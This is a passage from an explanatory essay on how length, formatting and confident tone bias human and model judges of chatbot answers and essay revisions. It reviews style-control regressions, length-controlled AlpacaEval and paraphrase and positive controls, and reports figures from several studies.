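| 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 6.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.04 | −0.20 | 45% |

In the first row, the judge ignores length and prefers the revisions for their other qualities. In the last row, the rewriting has made the essays slightly worse, and the judge prefers them only because they are longer. Collecting more essays would not help if they all had the same 30% increase in length. Even 20,000 pairs would only give a very precise estimate of the sum, without showing how to divide it between length and the other changes. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Arena mostly avoids it because the same two models can be compared many times with different gaps in length.

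Regression software may hide the problem. Many programs add a small penalty for large coefficients, so they return a single answer even when many answers fit the data equally well. With the usual penalty, on the sum of the squared coefficients, the essays would give about δ = 0.83 and γ = 0.11. The adjusted win rate would be 70%, as if length had made no difference, but that would be a result of the penalty and not evidence about the judge.

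Real rewriters are less uniform than this. Suppose that 100 of the essays grew by 10% and the other 100 by 50%, and that the judge preferred 64 revisions in the first group and 76 in the second. The averages are still 30% and 70%, but the two groups now give two equations. Solving them gives a γ of 3.8 and a win rate of about 60% at equal length. With only 100 pairs in each group, though, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted win rate runs from about 46% to 72%, so the revisions could be slightly worse than the originals or as good as their raw win rate implies. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because every revision was longer than its original.

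A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the regression could still attribute the benefit of finishing an essay to its added length. The rewriter determined which essays were expanded, and it may have added the most text to those missing the most. A two-paragraph answer that never reaches a conclusion needs more new text than a complete one and also has more room to improve.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) shows how badly adjusting for length in a regression can go. The study compared versions of a model before and after training in a particular response style, counting how often their answers contained a certain kind of disclosure. When the researchers added length to their regression, the estimated effect of the training changed sign. They discarded that result and instead told the models how long to make their answers. An evaluator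 of essays could do something similar by asking for revisions at several lengths, some shorter than the original, and choosing the length for each essay at random.

Borrowing a coefficient from elsewhere avoids the identification problem only if the two judges respond to length in the same way. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found Arena's style coefficients fairly stable over time, so borrowing from one month to the next on that site is probably safe. Other groups of voters can differ a good deal, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, found when they set up their own voting site at a machine-learning conference and online. They ran two rounds of voting about a week apart:

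| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| **Lists** | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| **Headers** | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| **Bold** | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

Some of the movement is noise, since each round had at most about a thousand usable votes, and the intervals for length and bold overlap between rounds. But the interval for lists is above Arena's figure in both rounds. A coefficient from chatbot users is an even weaker guide to how a teacher would mark essays, or how a model judge would apply a marking scheme.

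### When the extra length is substance

Even a precise length coefficient can mislead, because it may measure the value of what the extra words contain. Suppose an essay claims, without evidence, that a minimum wage did not reduce employment. A revision adds 80 words describing a study and explaining why its comparison was fair, and the judge prefers the revision for that reason. If this happens across many essays, longer revisions will win more often and γ will be large, although the judge does not favor length itself. Style control then subtracts the value of the evidence along with any benefit from padding.

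In Scale AI's data, for example, users preferred answers that took longer to load, though it is hard to believe that people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that a wait may give the impression of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the result. Some models may have been slow because they reasoned before answering, and the reasoning may have improved their answers. Scale AI did find that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder questions. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may have been a penalty for better answers.

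This is over-correction, and it could be severe for the essays. If all the added text were sound argument, the original 70% would be the right figure, and the adjusted 58% would hide most of a real improvement. If it were all padding, 58% would be closer. Someone has to read at least a sample of the added passages to find out which is the case.

Unmeasured style features cause the opposite error. Arena's regression has no term for varied vocabulary, confident phrasing or a neat opening paragraph, so any votes these attract raise the model's own coefficient. The problem is worse in rewriting, because a single rewriter tends to apply its habits to every text. If it opens every paragraph with a crisp topic sentence, adding that feature to the regression won't help, because it is as inseparable from "revised" as a uniform 30% increase in length. δ therefore mixes better substance with every habit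 that the regression has missed or can't separate. For chatbots, *What Wins a Vote?* likewise warns against reading the adjusted coefficient as pure skill.

The equation also assumes that effects add up in log-odds, so the same adjustment moves some win rates more than others. Subtracting 0.52 takes a 70% win rate down to 58% but a 95% one only to 92%. That is harmless, but the equation also assumes that style is worth the same regardless of substance, which is more doubtful. A list may help a reader follow instructions but get in the way of a personal essay. *What Wins a Vote?* tested whether formatting features reinforce one another, for instance whether bold matters more in an answer with headers, and found no reliable sign of it among ten combinations. That supports adding the formatting terms together, but it doesn't show that formatting is worth the same in a good answer as in a bad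 one, which is the interaction that matters for rewriting. The same study found that bold text made much less difference in longer conversations, and Arena's change to its search leaderboard is further evidence that style effects vary with the task.

If style control removed mainly bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with independent tests of ability. In the French study, the full set of controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one. This doesn't prove that the adjustment failed, because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what people want from a chatbot. But the adjusted number can't be assumed to be more accurate, and the study recommends publishing both. For the essays, that would mean reporting the 70%, the adjusted figure with its interval, and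 the source of the length coefficient.

Li and colleagues acknowledged most of this in 2024. They described their analysis as observational, meaning that it uses differences that already existed rather than ones an experimenter assigned, and they announced randomised trials of length and markdown as a next step. Chen and colleagues repeated the caveat when they added tone. Arena's current copy of the 2024 post still lists the trials as future work, and Arena does not appear to have published any.

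### Chatbots before and after feedback

*RSI Arena* comes closer to rewriting than an ordinary leaderboard because it compares the same chatbots before and after an attempt to improve them. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people voted on the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to train it. Huang and colleagues measured progress against a fixed reference, NVIDIA's own trained version of the starting model, which took part in both rounds.

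With style control, eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their gap to the reference, and the median gain was 28 points. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained gained the most, moving from 207 points behind the reference to 35 behind. For answers of matching style, its expected share of votes against the reference rose from 23% to 45%. Over the same period, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

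Voters on this site favored longer answers, which won 72% of the first-round votes that had a winner. The regression has already subtracted an estimated effect of length from the 172-point gain, so the gain is not simply a reward for longer answers. But the correction assumes that the effect is steady across a huge range. Going from 61 tokens to 508 could mean that the chatbot had started to answer questions it used to brush off, and the correction would then remove part of a real improvement. The correction could equally be too small, if voters especially disliked two-sentence answers. Huang and colleagues also estimated the coefficients separately in each round, so a chatbot's adjusted rating could move partly because the correction had changed.

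In an extra set of 65 comparisons after the second round, the reference model won 39 and lost 18 against the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained, but with style control the two had nearly the same rating. Either people were voting for length and formatting, or the reference model gave fuller and better-organised answers and the regression treated that advantage as style.

Huang and colleagues used twenty benchmarks to look for improvement without relying on voters. On the twelve they used to track progress, the median chatbot closed only two more percentage points of the gap between the untrained model and the reference. Chatbots that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on the benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19). The voters may still have been right, because some of the benchmarks test competition mathematics or programming, and a chatbot could become more useful in conversation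 without improving at those.

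## Do equal length, plain formatting or instructions to the judge remove the bias?

An evaluator can make the two versions equally long, strip out their formatting or tell the judge to ignore length and formatting, instead of correcting the votes afterwards. The first two methods remove the differences they target, but they can also remove some of the substance. Instructions are less reliable. In one experiment, the prompt that most improved a judge's agreement with people also slightly strengthened its preference for formatting.

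### Correcting a model judge for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that tests chatbots on 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the chatbot's is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and chatbots could raise it just by writing longer answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their regression has three terms:

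log-odds of a win = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ.

The first term is the overall strength of chatbot m compared with the reference model b. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the effect of length on this chatbot's results. The function tanh limits its output to between −1 and 1, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third term allows for instruction x being harder for one model than the other. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities. Arena's later regression uses the same idea, with one length coefficient for all chatbots.

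To test the correction, they asked chatbots to be as concise or as detailed as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent:

| Chatbot | Concise | Normal | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Normal, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| **Older GPT-4** | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| **Mixtral** | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

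GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers, but its corrected rate varied by only 10. The older GPT-4's corrected rate still rose 12 points from concise to detailed answers, nearly as much as its raw rate, though from a higher starting point. Some of that gain may reflect better answers.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so a judge can agree with them and still favour length.

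The regression can also overrate bad answers because they are short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% for answers of equal length. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this estimate to 12.2%. The regression would similarly overrate a rewriter that sometimes breaks off halfway through an essay.

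The formula has another weakness when applied to the invented essays. Suppose each revision is between 120 and 240 words longer than its original, with a standard deviation of 40. Then Δ/s lies between 3 and 6, where tanh is between 0.995 and 1. The length feature is almost the same in every pair, so the votes can't determine φ.

Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging the win rate for longer answers with the win rate for shorter ones. This did worse on all their tests and can't be calculated if every revision is longer than its original.

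### Making the texts equally long

In the previous section, the revision of the minimum wage essay adds 80 words about a study that supports the essay's main claim. If the original is 400 words long, the revision is 480. The extra words are needed, and each way of equalising the lengths affects them differently.

Truncating the revision at 400 words removes its last 80 words, which are probably the conclusion and not the evidence. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired 25 full answers with copies cut at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length. Five model judges chose the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. A truncated revision may therefore lose to its original only because it has no ending.

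Matching keeps the texts whole and drops pairs whose lengths differ too much. *SERL* (2025), a method for training models on their own judgments, counts a comparison only if the ratio of the two lengths is within a set band around 1. A 10% band would exclude the minimum-wage essay. In the earlier variation, half the essays grew by 10% and half by 50%, and the judge preferred the revision for 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. A 20% band would keep only the first half and report 64%. That figure is a fair result for those essays, but it leaves out the ones the rewriter changed most. A looser limit keeps more pairs but controls length less tightly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) allows one answer to be up to twice as long as the other, which would keep every essay that grew by 30%.

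Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, kept all the answers and changed what they were compared with. GPT-4 wrote a new set of reference answers for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and each test answer met a reference from its own band. People then judged the same comparisons. The test answers came from GPT-4 with three different prompts, one of which asked for detail, relevance and logic together. The win rates, in percent, were:

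| Prompt | People, original references | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched references | GPT-4, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concise** | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| **Detailed** | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| **Detailed, relevant and logical** | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns of figures and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the results differ from human preference by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair to Dubois and colleagues, because people's raw votes include the preference for length that they were trying to remove. The human votes on matched references are a better yardstick, and the regression's results differ from those by 6, 2 and 10 points. The regression still seems to lower the score of the third kind of answer too much, which was longer but which people preferred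 even at similar length. These gaps are only approximate, because the references differ between the two columns.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge an answer against three copies of itself pasted together, and the tripled version lost. They argue that length helps mainly because longer answers usually contain more information. If that is right, forcing texts to the same length limits how much a revision can add. This helps against padding but hurts when the original lacked something. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that shortening or expanding a text to fit a set length can change its meaning.

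The remaining option is to give the rewriter a word limit. The revision must then cut 80 words elsewhere to add its 80 words of evidence. If the judge still prefers it, extra length can't be the reason. Of the four methods, this one best rules out length as the cause, but it tests a new set of revisions, so it doesn't validate the 70% for the old ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) recommends stating a limit because many requests leave the right length undefined. It also reports that changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so the regression had not fully removed the effect of length. School essays often already have a word limit, and a revision that exceeds it fails part of the task.

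How much these controls matter depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 model judges it tested on a standard set of chatbot answers, but cautions against assuming the same for other tasks. Human judges may be more sensitive to length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) examined a collection of student essays in which human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with length and the model's marks had a weaker one. Some of the human correlation is presumably due to longer essays having more substance.

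### Stripping the formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 pairs of answers for each of several features, where the two answers differed only in whether they contained that feature. A judge with no preference would choose the version with the feature half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 87% for links, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. In several large sets of votes, people also tended to favour bold text and lists, but usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, and they did not favour links or emojis.

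Removing the feature from both versions makes these pairs identical, so the preference has to disappear. Retraining the judge is less certain to work. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that other researchers had retrained to resist several biases, though not formatting specifically. It still chose the version with bold text 77.5% of the time, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

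A short program can delete bold and header symbols and turn lists into ordinary lines. Alternatively, the evaluator can put both versions into one template, with the same headings and paragraph breaks. Neither method is quite neutral. List fragments make a clumsy paragraph, so stripping the formatting can hurt a revision written as a list. A model can rewrite the fragments as sentences, but it may change their meaning.

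Some formatting carries substance, too. The numbers in a set of instructions show which step comes first, the indentation of a Python program determines what it does, and the rows and columns in a table of unemployment rates show which country and year each figure belongs to. A sensible test is whether someone reading the plain version could still answer the same questions. If not, the plain version has to state in words what the formatting showed.

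Even when stripping leaves the substance intact, it won't correct a judge's misunderstanding of the text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a model judge had misscored by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning the same. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. Because the solutions were chosen for their large scoring errors, regression to the mean alone would probably have brought a few of those errors below two points.

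Formatting rarely overcomes a clear difference in correctness. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong maths answers professional formatting, such as step headings and typeset equations, and left the right answers in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 97.6% of the time, and the weakest of three judges, Gemma 4, did so 91.2% of the time. Formatting sways a judge most when two texts are close in substance, as a revision and its original often are.

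### Five judges and their preferences

Soumik measured preferences for formatting and length in the same five judges, then tried to improve the judges with different prompts. The experiments took place between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

The test used 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. To test formatting, the judges compared a markdown answer to each question with the same answer in plain prose, in both orders. To test length, they compared a short answer to each question, averaging 64 words, with an expanded one, averaging 178, that was supposed to add detail but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown (or longer) answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown (or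 longer) answer.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer | Chose complete over truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88% |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The preference for markdown varied with the subject. Claude chose markdown in every maths pair but had no overall preference in creative writing, where the five scores ranged from −0.45 to 0.40. The headline figures may therefore be too high for personal essays. Soumik suggests that structure may help readers of technical answers, which would make some of the preference legitimate.

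A small check with human readers suggests that people don't share most of the judges' preference for markdown. Two people, including Soumik, chose between the versions in 30 pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded a third volunteer who had clicked "Response 1" every time. Two readers are too few to show what readers in general prefer, especially when one of them designed the study, but the small sample alone can't explain the gap between their 57% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

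The judges clearly differ on length, but it is less clear that any of them disfavours longer answers. One of the paper's main claims is that all the models do, but its detailed results show three judges favouring longer answers. Soumik reports correcting an earlier calculation that confused an answer's length with its position on the screen, so the claim probably predates the correction. Claude's −0.12 amounts to only six pairs out of 50, which chance could easily produce unless most verdicts were ties. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the one it was meant to expand, so the longer answer was not always the padded one.

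### Did the better prompts reduce the bias?

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Four of the others show the pattern:

- *Order swapping* runs the comparison twice with the answers in opposite positions, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree.
- A *rubric*, or marking guide, has the judge score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5.
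- A *reasoning prompt* requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- The *combined prompt* uses all three.

Soumik then checked the verdicts against human votes on 400 pairs of chatbot answers from a collection called MT-Bench. The agreement rates, in percent, were:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapping | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
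| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |

The combined prompt brought Claude 11.5 points closer to the human votes and Gemini Flash 7.5 points closer. Both gains remain statistically significant after correction for 20 comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from the reasoning prompt also remains significant.

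But Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73 under the combined prompt. The reasoning prompt reduced it to 0.49 and reduced Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but Gemini Pro's agreement with people hardly changed. A judge's agreement with people can therefore improve without its bias shrinking, and vice versa. Order swapping changed the preference for markdown by at most 0.06, as expected, since it addresses position bias.

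The preference for longer answers mostly grew. Under the reasoning prompt, it rose in four judges and stayed the same in Gemini Pro. Under the combined prompt, it rose in four and fell in Gemini Pro. GPT-4o's preference went from −0.04 to 0.28. Perhaps a judge that has to list each answer's merits finds more to list in the longer one. An evaluator who adopts the reasoning prompt to reduce formatting bias should then measure length bias again.

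Some of the gains in agreement may be unrelated to style. People rated 97 of the 400 pairs as ties, while Gemini Flash rated 17 as ties under the plain prompt and 65 under the combined one. Rating more pairs as ties could bring its verdicts closer to the human votes even if it judged the answers no better. This can't explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

Extra ties lower accuracy when one answer is plainly better. On LLMBar, a set of cases in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, order swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. The combined prompt had helped Llama on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. For the 200 essays, putting the revision first in a random half of the pairs would balance out any position bias without creating ties.

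### Warnings, second thoughts and marking guides

A more direct approach is to name the bias in the instructions. Yin and colleagues compared warning the judge before it reads the answers with asking it afterwards to check its verdict for the bias and decide again. They tested three models on seven biases, using about 500 cases for each.

The warning didn't help against formatting bias, and accuracy fell slightly for all three judges, by two to four cases in 500. The critique raised accuracy for all three, with the largest gain for Gemma 4, from 91.2% to 95.6%. Results for length were similar, with Gemma 4 rising from 76.4% to 91.6% with the critique but slipping to 75.4% with the warning. Fake citations were the exception, because the warning helped more than the critique. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 cases when that answer had invented sources. The warning corrected 62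 of those errors, while the critique corrected only 28. Typically, the critique identified the citation as fake but still described the verdict as unbiased.

In the tests of formatting, fake citations and confident wording, however, the embellished answer was always the wrong one. A judge that penalized all formatting or citations would have scored perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether a warned judge would mark down a good revision for having a useful table or a real source. An evaluator could test this by including some pairs in which the better text is also more polished.

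Marking guides seem to help when they specify what a good answer contains. The general rubric in Soumik's experiment changed agreement by between −1.0 and 2.2 points. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had models grade exam answers with a guide built from the official solution, and reports that even small judges showed no length bias. Without the guide, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer, which is a problem for essays that have none. A teacher could still write specific requirements, for example that the essay must describe what happened to employment and give evidence for it.

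*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that the order of a guide's criteria and the labels for its scores can shift a judge's marks. Detailed guides help on reasoning tasks but can hurt on coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria.

### Tone and expressed confidence

A revision with no formatting and the same length as its original can still sound more confident. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with an affirmative tone 89% of the time, an effect about as strong as that of bold text.

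*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama 3 8B, a small model, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers originally, but only 48% once they sounded uncertain. The larger Llama 3 70B went from 95% to 92%. The judges were given the right answer, so a reference solution does not necessarily protect a weak judge from this bias. Human judges in the study assessed correctness and ignored the phrasing. Confident phrases also slightly lowered the models' acceptance of correct answers, so the bias is not simply a preference for confidence.

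Of the three interventions, only instructions to the judge address tone. Yin and colleagues gave wrong answers confident wording and right answers hesitant wording, then tested whether a warning helped judges. It raised one judge's accuracy from 92.4% to 96.0% and another's from 92.8% to 96.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 99.0%. These questions had known answers, and an essay's argument is harder to check.

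Deleting every "may" and "clearly" before judging, as a program strips out bold text, would remove signs of confidence but also change some claims. Some hedges are honest qualifications, as in the rewritten conference papers.

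## What do content-preserving paraphrases reveal about a judge's preference?

An evaluator can test how a revision's tone, vocabulary and expressed confidence affect a judge's score by rewriting the original in the revision's style without adding content. This version, a *paraphrase control*, makes the same claims as the original, so a judge who consistently scores it higher is responding to style.

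### Making and scoring the control

For the 200 invented essays, the test has four steps:

1. Compare the originals with the revisions and note how the style changed, for example in sentence length, vocabulary and the number of hedging words.
2. Have a model or a person rewrite each original in the new style, keeping every claim and adding none.
3. Have the same judge score the original, the control and the revision separately, with the same marking guide and no labels.
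4. Subtract the original's mean score from the control's, and the control's from the revision's.

The originals average 6.0, the controls 6.7 and the revisions 7.0. So style alone can produce 0.7 of the one-point gain, and the revisions score 0.3 higher than the controls. The controls correspond to the "old content, new style" cell of the table in the opening section, and the same caution about interactions applies.

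*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting instructions that an evaluator could adapt for the second step. The rewriter must keep every number, citation and technical term, stay close to the original length and add nothing new. It sees only one section of a paper at a time, so it can't bring in material from the others.

The invented revisions are 30% longer than the originals, so a control of the original length would miss any credit the judge gives for length. But a model that has to write 30% more will tend to add detail, which changes the content. One solution is to make two controls, one at the original length and one padded with repetition. If they scored 6.4 and 6.7, padding would account for 0.3 of the 0.7.

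### Why one score per text is not enough

Model judges don't always give the same text the same score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review the same ten papers ten times each. For four of the models, the scores for a single paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a ten-point scale. It was 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a judge like Gemini, a 0.7-point difference between two versions of one essay means very little.

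Averaging over 200 essays greatly reduces the effect of scatter. If the standard deviation is 0.5, scatter alone gives the difference between two means a 95% margin of about 0.1 either way. If it is 1.24, the margin is 0.24, and the last 0.3 of the invented gain could be anything from 0.06 to 0.54. Scoring every text five times would reduce that margin to 0.11. But repeated scoring won't correct for a clumsy paraphrase, so it also helps to make more than one control for at least some of the essays.

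In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), two Gemma judges disagreed more about some texts than others, and the size of the gap between their scores correlated most strongly with length and stylistic features. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and made two edited versions of each, one about 30% shorter and the other without hedging or rhetorical emphasis. Both judges then scored the edited versions and, for comparison, the unchanged texts three times.

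The gaps between the two judges' scores on the unchanged texts closely matched the earlier ones (a correlation of 0.93), so they weren't random noise. But neither edit changed them noticeably. Length and style predicted the disagreement but didn't cause it. The regressions behind style control also start from correlations, so they could mistakenly treat length and style as causes. However, the experiment doesn't show that the two judges ignore style, because the gap would stay the same if both gave confident prose an extra half point.

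### Positive controls

Suppose the paraphrase controls had scored 6.0, the same as the originals. Style might not affect the judge's scores, but the restyling might also have been too slight to detect, or the judge might give nearly every essay a 6. A *positive control*, in which the evaluator checks that the test detects a known difference, helps distinguish these explanations.

The essays need two checks. To check that the judge can detect the restyling, the evaluator can tell it to reward polished prose and see whether the controls now beat the originals. To check that the judge responds to substance, the evaluator can remove the evidence from some essays and see whether their scores fall.

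*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) shows why the second check matters. The researchers wrote answers to ten tasks with five requirements each, so they knew how many requirements every answer met. All three judges passed the easy test of calling a tie when two answers were identical. When two answers met the same requirements in different words, one judge, Qwen-32B, had a false-preference rate of 25.8%. A stricter prompt reduced that rate to zero, but the judge then detected a real difference of one requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the other cases ties. Testing only equal answers would have missed this loss.

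### Confident and hedged versions of 504 papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, in four ways each. One version sounded confident and another hedged. The other two imitated the English of native and non-native speakers, with differences in vocabulary and phrasing but no grammatical mistakes. Each of six model judges reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

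The main comparisons are between two rewrites of the same paper, so side effects that both rewrites share should cancel. These are the results for confidence, in percent of papers (a judge "accepts" a paper if it gives at least a 5):

| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
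| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| **Gemma 3** | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3 VL** | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **GLM 4.7** | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

Every judge favoured the confident version over the hedged one, and all six differences are statistically significant. The confident version scored higher 1.3 times as often as the hedged version with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7.0 times as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Native-like wording made no significant difference to any judge's overall ratings.

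Claude would have accepted 106 of the papers only in their confident version and 14 only in their hedged version. Some decisions change by chance. Claude also reversed its decision on 16% of papers between the native-like and non-native-like versions, but almost equally in both directions. The evidence of bias is therefore the imbalance between 106 and 14 rather than their total. Gemini reversed 25% of its decisions in the confidence comparison and 22% in the language comparison, so most of its reversals were probably due to chance. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision because their average ratings were around 7 and 8, far above the threshold.

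Claude had the strongest preference for confident wording, even though its scores on the original papers were closer to human reviewers' scores than any other judge's were. By the measure that Macharla Vasu and colleagues used, Claude was closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer was.

### Could the test have detected a preference for native-like English?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran a positive control on 126 of the papers. They told the judges to place substantial weight on linguistic style but did not mention native speakers. Claude scored the native-like version higher for 44% of papers and the non-native-like version higher for 10%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 3 also significantly preferred native-like wording, so these four judges could evidently tell the versions apart.

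Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no significant preference even under this instruction. GLM's results were even, at 37% each way. The two models may not have followed the instruction, or the differences may have been too subtle for them to detect. Either way, their original null results are less reassuring than those of the other four.

The biased prompt also left out the marking criteria and the rating descriptions, which could have affected the results. This seems not to matter, at least for Claude. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed this material without adding the instruction about style, Claude had no preference between native-like and non-native-like wording.

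Passing the positive control shows only that the test can detect a strong bias. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 scored the native-like version higher for 17% of papers and the non-native-like version higher for 14%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 8 percentage points, so a small preference could still exist. GPT-5.5 and three other judges gave native-like papers slightly higher scores for clarity, which wording should affect, but that difference didn't carry over into the overall rating.

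### Rewarding confidence or punishing hedges?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that model judges reward confident rhetoric. Their scores for the unmodified papers suggest that the judges mostly punish hedging:

| Judge | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
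| **Gemma 3** | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| **Qwen3 VL** | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| **GLM 4.7** | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges scored the hedged version significantly below the original. Only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident version significantly above the original, and by about a tenth of a point. Claude and Gemini scored the original higher than both rewrites. A rewriting loop that only made these papers sound more confident would have gained little with any judge here and lost half a point with Gemini.

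Rewriting may also have hurt the papers in ways unrelated to confidence. For example, Claude Opus 5 was instructed to remove every reference to an appendix. If the originals still referred to proofs and extra experiments in an appendix, a judge might have given them credit for that.

The hedged versions also differed more from the originals than the confident versions did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The rate of boosters (words such as "clearly" and "certainly") changed less, from 1.9 per 1,000 words in the originals to 3.2 in the confident versions and 0.7 in the hedged ones.

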